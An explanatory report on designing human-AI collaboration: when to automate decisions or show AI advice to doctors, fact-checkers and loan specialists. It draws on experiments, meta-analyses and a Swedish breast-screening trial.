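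A hospital can still use old records to find out how well its doctors would have to handle the AI's advice to be more accurate than the AI. It needs only their unaided decisions, the AI's answers on the same patients and the outcomes. In the knee study, only the AI was right in 284 cases and only the radiologist in 223. If the radiologists wrongly gave up 21 of their 223 right answers, as they did, they would make 202 right overrides. To beat the AI, they would have to make fewer than 202 wrong overrides, so they would have to adopt at least 83 of the AI's 284 right answers, or 29%, but they adopted 16%. A hospital could compare a target like this with the adoption rates in similar studies before paying for a trial.

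## Decide when to show advice and when to automate

A hospital can divide its cases between automation, doctors advised by AI and unaided doctors in too many ways to test them all. In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues measure a single curve and use it to calculate how accurate decisions would be under each division.

The curve V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x of a particular outcome, such as readmission. The AI's confidence p in its recommendation is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, which is also how often automation would be right on such cases.

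V(x) already reflects everything people do with the advice, including distrusting it, double-counting it or making less effort because of it, so the hospital doesn't need a theory of how its doctors think. Economists call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information about behaviour needed to make the choice.

### From the curve to a rule

Suppose a hospital shows a group of junior doctors the AI's probability for 100 patients and records how often they decide correctly.

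| Displayed chance of readmission | Patients | Doctors right, V(x) | Automation right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 90% | 95% | Automate |
| 40% | 20 | 74% | 60% | Show the advice |
| 60% | 20 | 74% | 60% | Show the advice |
| 95% | 30 | 90% | 95% | Automate |

For each probability x, the hospital shows the doctors the AI's advice if V(x) is higher than the larger of x and 1 − x, and automates the decision otherwise. At 95%, automation does better because the doctors sometimes override the AI when they shouldn't. At 60%, the AI is close to guessing and the doctors have information it lacks, so showing them the advice does better.

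An ideal user never does worse than the AI alone, so people are misusing the advice wherever V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x.

The hospital must also decide what to tell the doctors about the 40 patients it leaves to them. It could show each patient's probability or only the group's average, which is 50%. Suppose doctors who see 50% are right 72% of the time.

| Rule | Right decisions per 100 patients |
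|---|---|
| Automate everything | 81.0 |
| Show the advice on everything | 83.6 |
| Automate the 60 confident cases, show only the average on the rest | 85.8 |
| Automate the 60 confident cases, show each probability on the rest | 86.6 |

Showing each probability gives higher accuracy because V is convex, meaning that the curve bends upwards. If you mix cases with two different probabilities and display their average, accuracy is never higher than the average of the accuracies at the two original probabilities. Here, displaying the average gives 72% accuracy, while showing each probability gives 74%. The same holds for any way of making the AI's probabilities less precise, as long as the displayed figures remain calibrated. So if V is convex, full disclosure is best for every case that the hospital doesn't automate.

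If an ideal user's effort is fixed and her evidence is independent of the AI's, her curve is convex. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the general reason. Someone who chooses the best action after learning a probability gains, on average, when the probabilities are more spread out, because she has more chances to adapt her decision to the case.

### When hiding information raises accuracy

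Effort can change the shape of the curve. In the accept-or-solve model, the doctor who is right for 90% of patients and has an effort penalty of 0.5 solves every case below 65% confidence and accepts every recommendation above it. Her accuracy therefore drops from 90% to 65% as the AI's confidence passes 65%. This drop makes the curve non-convex, which a hospital can exploit.

Suppose all the AI's recommendations in the running example are "readmission". The hospital pools the 20 patients at 55% with 19 of the 30 at 75% and displays their average, just under 65%, for all 39. The doctor now solves all 39 cases, which raises her accuracy from 88% to almost 91% but lowers her utility from 0.66 to 0.62 because of the extra work. The hospital has made her do more work than she would have chosen to, without misleading her, since the display is still calibrated.

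Whether advice can lower accuracy depends on how a model defines effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a rational user who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much more information to gather. The effort this takes depends on how much uncertainty the extra information removes. Under this assumption, they prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible states of the world, such as "will return" and "won't return". But in the accept-or-solve model, solving a case takes effort k however sure the doctor already is, and advice can lower her accuracy even on a yes-or-no question.

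A fixed cost of this kind seems realistic when a doctor has to open a file or call a patient back before she can learn anything. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, analyses a reviewer who faces one and finds that the best advice is coarse and built around the beliefs at which she starts or stops reviewing.

With three or more states, advice can do harm even under Chen and colleagues' cost. In their example, a treatment is mildly useful for some patients, very useful for others and harmful for the rest. The advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip an investigation she would otherwise have done, so she misses something valuable. Readmission has only two outcomes, but this problem can arise when choosing between several diagnoses.

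### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on people who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, as about 65% were. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated it against the known answers. Participants saw the AI's probability that each statement was true and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a larger prize for accurate probabilities.

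In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability shown. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, but their accuracy varied with the probability displayed. When the AI displayed 50%, they were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than automation. When it displayed less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The curve of accuracy against displayed probability was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

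Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, used this curve to calculate the best rule with automation, the best rule without it, and some simpler alternatives. They registered the rules they would test before the second stage, so they could not choose them after seeing the results. In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five rules.

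| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide it on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three average probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

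Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. With automation, the rule that the method ranked first was the most accurate. Without automation, the method ranked the exact probability first, but the three averages did better by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Some predictions were easier than others. The third row only repeats the first stage with new people. In the top two rows, the AI decides about half of the statements or more, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those instead of observing it. An error in predicting how well people do on the remaining statements therefore shrinks by about half in the total.

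The display with three averages is a harder test of the method, because first-stage participants never saw averages. It showed 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on which of three ranges contained the AI's probability. The method predicted that people would be 73% accurate when shown 24% and 79% accurate when shown 81%, and they were 73% and 78% accurate. The learning-to-defer approach, which assumes people are as accurate on a case as they would be unaided, would have predicted 61% and 74%.

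### Why showing the advice added so little

Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing its probability on the others raised accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was small because the curve V is nearly flat between about 33% and 69%. In that range, people who know only that 57% of the remaining statements are true do about as well as people who see the AI's probability for each one. A convex curve guarantees that disclosure doesn't lower accuracy, but the gain depends on how much the curve bends over the cases people still decide.

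Without automation, the AI's probability was much more useful, raising accuracy by about 3.5 points. Most of this gain came from cases where the AI was confident, which a hospital that could automate would never give to people. The best policy for the radiologists discussed earlier also hid the AI's prediction in most of the cases it assigned to them.

Hiding the AI's probability looks even better when time is counted. People took 44.6 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with the probability shown. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, this fell to 20 seconds under the best rule and to 16 seconds under the rule that hid the probability, because that rule automates slightly more.

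The best rule beat full automation by 1.6 points. At 20 seconds per statement, that is about 20 minutes of human work for each additional right answer. A newspaper might spend that time on a damaging claim but not on routine checks. The choice again depends on human effort, which V(x) leaves out unless the designer adds it to the measure of performance.

The designers also could not have gained much by combining people's own estimates with the AI's. The researchers built a statistical rule to combine them, using the estimates people gave after seeing the AI's probability. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best rule in the table. To do much better, a system would need new evidence, such as the opinion of the second person who breaks ties in the arrangement described earlier.

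### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People who ignore good advice may underestimate the AI's accuracy or overestimate their own. We can't tell which from the curve, because both lead to the same decisions. When participants said they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time, which suggests overconfidence.

To measure the two faults separately, Agarwal and colleagues had to reconstruct how strong people's own evidence was. They used the estimates people made in the condition without the AI's probability, where differences between estimates could come only from people's own evidence, and they allowed for effort. They then worked out how people had combined their evidence with the AI's probability when they saw both.

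An ideal user with the same evidence would have been 2.2 points more accurate. Correcting only the weight people gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting only the weight they gave the AI's probability would have raised it by 0.1. So people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but relied too heavily on their own evidence.

In the log-odds equation used for the radiologists, the fact-checkers' weights were 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own evidence. Suppose that half of all statements are true, a participant's own search suggests a 30% chance that this one is, and the AI displays 75%. If the two sources are independent, she should put the chance at 56%. With the fact-checkers' weights, she puts it at 38% and marks the statement false. With the radiologists' weights, she would put it at 39%.

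The fact-checkers and radiologists made errors that look the same but need different remedies. The fact-checkers needed to learn how often their own searches misled them, and praising the AI would have helped little. The radiologists gave the AI little weight, which suggests that they needed to learn how good it was, although this is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Two experiments on such different tasks are not enough to establish this.

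Reduced effort mattered less. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it displayed 50%. Overall, showing the AI's probability reduced the time spent by about 8% and made people less likely to use outside sources. But the accuracy of their own evidence fell by only 0.1 points on average, which is indistinguishable from no change. It fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, but the best rule automates those anyway.

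This result may not carry over to jobs where effort responds more to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a more precise AI cut recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and recruiters were more accurate with a less precise AI. V would probably not be convex there. A hospital that copied the fact-checkers' rule without measuring its own curve could make its decisions worse.

### What changes with a stronger AI

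If V describes people rather than a particular AI, a hospital can keep the curve and replace only the distribution of AI probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | Automate everything | Show advice on everything | Best rule | Share that people decide under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
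| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the stronger AI, people still decide roughly one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. The gain shrinks because most of those statements lie at the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, and people do only slightly better there.

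By contrast, requiring a person to make every decision becomes worse for accuracy as the AI improves. With GPT-4o, showing people the advice on everything was slightly more accurate than automation. With Sol and web access, it is 3.4 points less accurate, because people still override the AI even though it is right more often.

Even the remaining 0.4 points may be too optimistic. The participants who produced the curve had evidence their AI lacked, because they could search the web and it could not. Sol can search too, and if it is still unsure afterward, a person who runs the same searches may well be no more accurate than Sol, whereas the old curve implies 62% accuracy for people at a displayed probability of 50%.

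Problems with the official answers also limit the comparison. The researchers checked 20 statements that Sol seemed to get wrong and found that the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12. If that proportion is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and some statements that appear to need a person may just have faulty official answers.

### Does the curve stay the same when the rule changes?

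All these calculations assume that people's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, not on its wording or the rule that produced it. For example, people shown 50% would have to be equally accurate whether the AI gave every case 50% or the hospital mixed cases of 40% and 60%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, object that this assumption fails when the person's evidence and the AI's are dependent, even after taking the true answer into account. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a doctor and an AI always have the same evidence. When that evidence is evenly balanced, the AI displays 50% and the doctor has to guess, so she is right half the time. Now suppose the hospital groups together patients about whom the AI is certain, half of whom will return, and displays 50% for all of them. The doctor has the same conclusive evidence as the AI, so she is right every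 time. V(50%) would therefore have to equal both 50% and 100%.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that dependence can break the assumption, and respond mainly with evidence from the experiment. Dependence was weak there, with a correlation between the AI's probabilities and people's unaided estimates of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The predictions were also close, although participants were not ideal users and their evidence was not fully independent of the AI's.

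The largest prediction error is the kind that dependence between people's evidence and the AI's would cause. Without the AI's probability, people were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. The researchers calculate that people would have been right 73.5% of the time if their evidence had matched the AI's exactly, so the result is about a quarter of the way from the prediction to that extreme.

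Even a miss of 1.6 points matters when predicting the benefit of advice. The first-stage curve implied that showing people the AI's probability on every case would improve accuracy by 6.2 points, but the benefit was about 3.5 points in the second stage. A little over half of the gap arose because people did better alone than predicted. The rest arose because second-stage participants did worse with the advice than first-stage participants, which is unrelated to the assumption. The method was good at ranking rules and predicting accuracy, but it overestimated this benefit by more than three quarters. A hospital that wants to know the benefit should measure unaided performance directly, which is usually easy.

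The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the numerical estimates. Even if accuracy depends on the whole mix of cases behind a displayed probability, full disclosure is still best on the cases people decide, as long as mixing cases never leads to higher accuracy than separating them, and nothing in the fact-checking data suggests that it does. But the experiment doesn't show that the method works in radiology, where the person and the AI examine the same image and their evidence overlaps much more.

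### Why loan specialists did better with a yes or no

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested advice where the overlap was about as large as it can be. They asked 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience, to approve or reject real past applications whose outcomes were known. The AI had all the information the specialists saw, and more. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

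| What the specialists saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

A plain approve-or-reject recommendation with a 50% cut-off beat showing the full probability by 4 points, and specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 7 points, and the estimate falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each person got. The cut-off matters, because the other two cut-offs did no better than no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that the best cut-off would be close to the point at which someone who knew only the AI's probability would switch from rejecting to approving.

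Their explanation is that specialists gave the AI too little weight. A specialist who dislikes an application will often reject it when the AI displays 60%, although she should approve it. The message "above 50%" also covers applications at 90% or more, so it sounds like a stronger endorsement and she follows it. She doesn't need the exact figure, because her own reading adds nothing to the AI's and the right decision depends only on whether the probability is above 50%.

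The result reverses if the specialist's doubts are informative. Suppose 50 of 100 applications have a 95% chance of repayment and the other 50 have a 65% chance. When she sees these figures, she approves all the applications at 95% and rejects 20 of those at 65%. When she sees only "above 50%", she approves all 100 and is right in about 80 cases.

| | Right with the full probability | Right with "above 50%" |
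|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 she would reject, 13 would repay (65%, as in the rest of the group) | 74 | 80 |
| Of the 20 she would reject, 8 would repay | 84 | 80 |

In the first row, her doubts are noise, and the coarse message stops her from acting on them. In the second row, she can spot bad applications that the AI rates too highly, but the coarse message keeps her from using that knowledge. The loan experiment resembles the first row. The fact-checkers were closer to the second, because they could search the web and their AI couldn't.

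Agarwal and colleagues' own data supports this explanation. They recalculated the best rule without automation for a designer who only wants people to follow the AI. The curve for that aim is not convex, and the best display becomes a two-way signal with a cut-off at about 52%. The two papers agree because, when a person has no evidence of her own to add, making her follow the AI is the same goal as making her accurate.

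The experiments also presented advice in different formats. The loan specialists read a yes or no in words, while the fact-checkers saw averages as percentages, and nobody has compared the two formats on the same task. The fact-checkers did as well with three averages as with the exact probability, even though the averages were coarser.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence to overcome underuse may improve accuracy only until people learn what the displayed figures mean. In one version that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the AI displays 100% whenever its probability is at least 75%. If people took the figures at face value, accuracy without automation would reach 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated figures. A two-way recommendation avoids this problem because it doesn't misrepresent the AI's prediction.

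Automating the loan decisions would have been more accurate than showing specialists any kind of advice. The AI alone was right 82% of the time, eight percentage points more than specialists with the best display. Coarse advice is therefore mainly useful where a person must make the decision but has no information that the AI lacks.

A hospital can check from old records whether its doctors are in that position. Among patients with the same AI-predicted probability, it can compare how often those the doctors expected to return did so with how often the others did. If the first group returned more often, the doctors' predictions add information, which a yes-or-no recommendation could suppress. If not, the hospital should automate where the law allows, and otherwise test a yes-or-no recommendation.

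## Compare the predictions with trials

When advice helps less than a model predicted, the size of the shortfall doesn't show which assumption failed. In the running example with no effort cost, the accept-or-solve model predicts that advice will raise the doctor's accuracy from 90% to 92.5%. In a trial with 2,000 patients, she would make 1,850 right decisions, compared with 1,800 unaided. If she makes only 1,810, she falls 40 short of the prediction.

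### Where the missing benefit went

Guo and colleagues offer a way to account for the other 40. Their framework treats the doctor's own answer and the AI's as two recommendations, one of which becomes the decision. It then compares her score with three others:

- The baseline is the best score without collaboration, from always using the doctor's answer or always using the AI's. Here it is 1,800.
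- The benchmark is the best attainable score with collaboration, by a rational user who knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything on display. Here it is 1,850.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who sides with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real doctor, but picks the disagreements where this helps most.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and actual performance is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the most that collaboration could have added.

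If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's at each confidence level, they disagree about 504 of the 2,000 patients.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 75% | 180 | 45 | 135 |
| 55% | 184 | 22 | 162 |

An ideal user sides with the AI only in the 140 disagreements at 95%, and gains 95 − 45 = 50 right decisions. A doctor can end up with 1,810 in several ways:

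| How often she follows the AI | Opposing answers adopted (right, wrong) | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too rarely | 28 (19, 9) | 1,810 | 40 | 0 |
| As often as she should | 140 (75, 65) | 1,850 | 0 | 40 |
| Too often | 180 (95, 85) | 1,830 | 20 | 20 |

If a doctor follows the AI too rarely, she is wrong about how accurate it is overall, or about how accurate she is. Telling her both accuracies might be enough to correct this. It would do little for a doctor who already follows the AI as often as she should, because she needs help seeing which recommendations to trust.

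The hospital should also recalculate the benchmark from the trial data, because the forecast may have been wrong even if the doctors used the advice correctly. One of the doctors described earlier also averages 90% but is more accurate than the AI on every kind of case. Her benchmark is 1,800, the same as her baseline, so the advice could not have produced the predicted gain of 50. The forecast was wrong for her because it assumed that human error is uniform.

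Ignoring effort can also distort the analysis. With an effort penalty of 0.5, the original doctor's rational choices give 1,760 right decisions, and a score based only on accuracy would count the missing 90 as reliance loss.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI alone scored higher than people who had its advice in almost every condition. It also scored higher than the constrained benchmark, which means people followed its advice so rarely that they would have done worse than the AI even if they had chosen the best times to follow it. But the full benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score, so complementarity was hardly possible, and Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying it.

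The second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People achieved complementarity in every condition but gained only a small part of the possible improvement. The paper suggested that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but the reanalysis found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so reducing their overall trust in the AI would have helped little.

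In the third trial, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is the least certain finding, because separating the two losses requires each person's answer without the AI, and people who saw its prediction from the start never gave one.

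The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats the recorded outcomes as if they were known probabilities, so the rational user in effect knows the right answers. This can count unavoidable errors as discrimination loss, the same fault they find in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and report that it supports the same conclusions. The hotel-review finding holds regardless, because even an estimate that is too high left little room to improve on the AI.

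### The average result across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues updated in October 2026, contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 paper.

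Both analyses measure effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

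Help from AI usually improves people's performance, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The benefit over people alone may be somewhat overstated for generative AI, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The comparison with the better of the two rests on far less evidence (171 effect sizes from 54 experiments), and the effect shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

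In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were the better of the two, with an average effect of +0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.54.

The simplest model cannot produce that second figure. Its user solves a case herself only when she is more accurate on it than the AI, so her accuracy with advice never falls below the AI's, even if she sometimes defers to save effort. People who do worse with a stronger AI's advice than the AI does alone must therefore be overriding it on cases where they are less accurate, because they misjudge either its reliability or their own.

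Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The adoption formula from the section on disagreements gives this explanation some support. If errors were independent, people judging birds must have adopted at least 65% of the right advice that opposed them, and more if they adopted any wrong advice. They could evidently tell right advice from wrong. The hotel result doesn't require this ability, because people would have produced it by adopting 78% of all opposing advice, right or wrong.

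The type of task also mattered. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two averages was significant. The models in this report describe choices between options, so we can infer little from them about writing or design.

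People assisted by newer AI still do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably old too.

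### Experiments that give people no chance to learn

The average may be low partly because most experiments don't let people learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers.

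| Conditions | Average effect against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This fits the evidence that people revise their beliefs about an AI slowly, over more cases than most experiments contain. But none of the studies varied feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the last row of the table rests on only 24 effect sizes. A forecaster should at least ask whether users will find out when they were wrong. A doctor who never hears what happened to her patients, for example, is closer to the first row than to the second.

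### A screening trial in which AI helped

The largest trial considered here had a much better result. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

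The percentages count a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers (338 compared with 262), but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed, and the trial did not measure deaths.

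### Triage or advice?

In this trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. It also advised the radiologists by showing them the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They read the image first without the marks, then with them. Under the protocol that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they were also to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

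Only mammograms with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, had two readers, so there were 44% fewer readings with AI than without: 61,248 compared with 109,692 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

Triage is a poor explanation for the additional cancers, because it took a reader away from most mammograms and added none. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, a second reader normally finds another 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The loss here was probably smaller, since 208 of the first 244 cancers detected with AI were on mammograms that scored 10 and so still had two readers. Fewer readings alone should still have lowered detection slightly, but it rose by 1.4 per 1,000. Reduced fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session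 to decide which group to read.

That leaves the information the AI gave the radiologists, but the risk score served as both triage and advice. Among mammograms with a score of 10, one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 164 in the whole AI group at that stage. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew this to be more alert when reading high-risk images and less ready to recall women with low scores. No group in the trial had triage without marks, or marks with two readers for every mammogram, so the results can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall instruction.

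The radiologists did not always follow the AI. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk category, despite the instruction. They also suggest that detection rose during the trial because radiologists got used to the AI and learned from the follow-up of recalled women. If so, the trial provided the feedback that most laboratory experiments lack.

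Other screening studies support a real but perhaps smaller effect of advice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection by 13.8% in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Triage can't explain that gain, because there was no second reading to reassign. The review warns against averaging the Korean and Swedish results, because the studies addressed different questions.

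The Swedish trial cannot establish complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. Data from the first 40,000 women screened with AI support offer a hint. Radiologists recalled 861 of them and found 244 cancers, 36 of them in women whom the AI had scored below 10. An AI that recalled the 861 women with the highest scores would have missed those 36, because 2,875 women had a score of 10. To match the radiologists, it would have had to find at least 36 cancers that they overlooked. The radiologists also had information about symptoms such as lumps, which the AI lacked. Nobody ran the AI on the other group's images during the trial, but the researchers planned to store the mammograms for reanalysis, which could provide a better answer.

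### Is complementarity the right test?

The comparison with the AI alone matters mainly where automation is an option. The screening trial could reasonably omit it, because radiologists in Sweden already read every image and the practical question was whether fewer of them could do at least as well with AI.

Guo and colleagues' reanalyses show that a yes-or-no test for complementarity can mislead, even where automation is an option. The people judging hotel reviews had almost no chance of achieving complementarity, so their failure to do so is little evidence of how they used advice. Those answering law school questions achieved it but still missed most of the available gain. In both cases, the share of the attainable gain that people achieved is more informative, although it depends on a benchmark that is hard to estimate.

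A relative test can also become easier to pass because people get worse. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared results before and after, so other changes may explain the drop. But if AI use caused it, a hospital that measured unaided performance only after adopting AI would overestimate the benefit of the advice.

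Ferrario and colleagues object to using complementarity as a gold standard. It ignores the size and cost of a gain, as well as fairness, robustness and accountability, and a good average can hide worse results for a group of patients. In the screening trial, for example, radiologists with AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). That difference may be due to chance, but someone who looked only at the overall detection rate would miss it.

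They propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI together form a reliable process. Other evidence would include whether performance survives updates to the AI and whether users are properly trained. They want to help people affected by a decision, such as patients, judge when to accept it. They also want researchers to report how much time and attention a gain requires, because a small improvement that needs constant monitoring may not be worthwhile.

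The wider list of evidence is sensible, but it is less clear that it should include complementarity, meaning whether the radiologist and the AI together do better than either one alone. That comparison matters to a hospital choosing between them, but it is of little use to a woman deciding whether to trust a clear mammogram, who needs to know how often such results are wrong.
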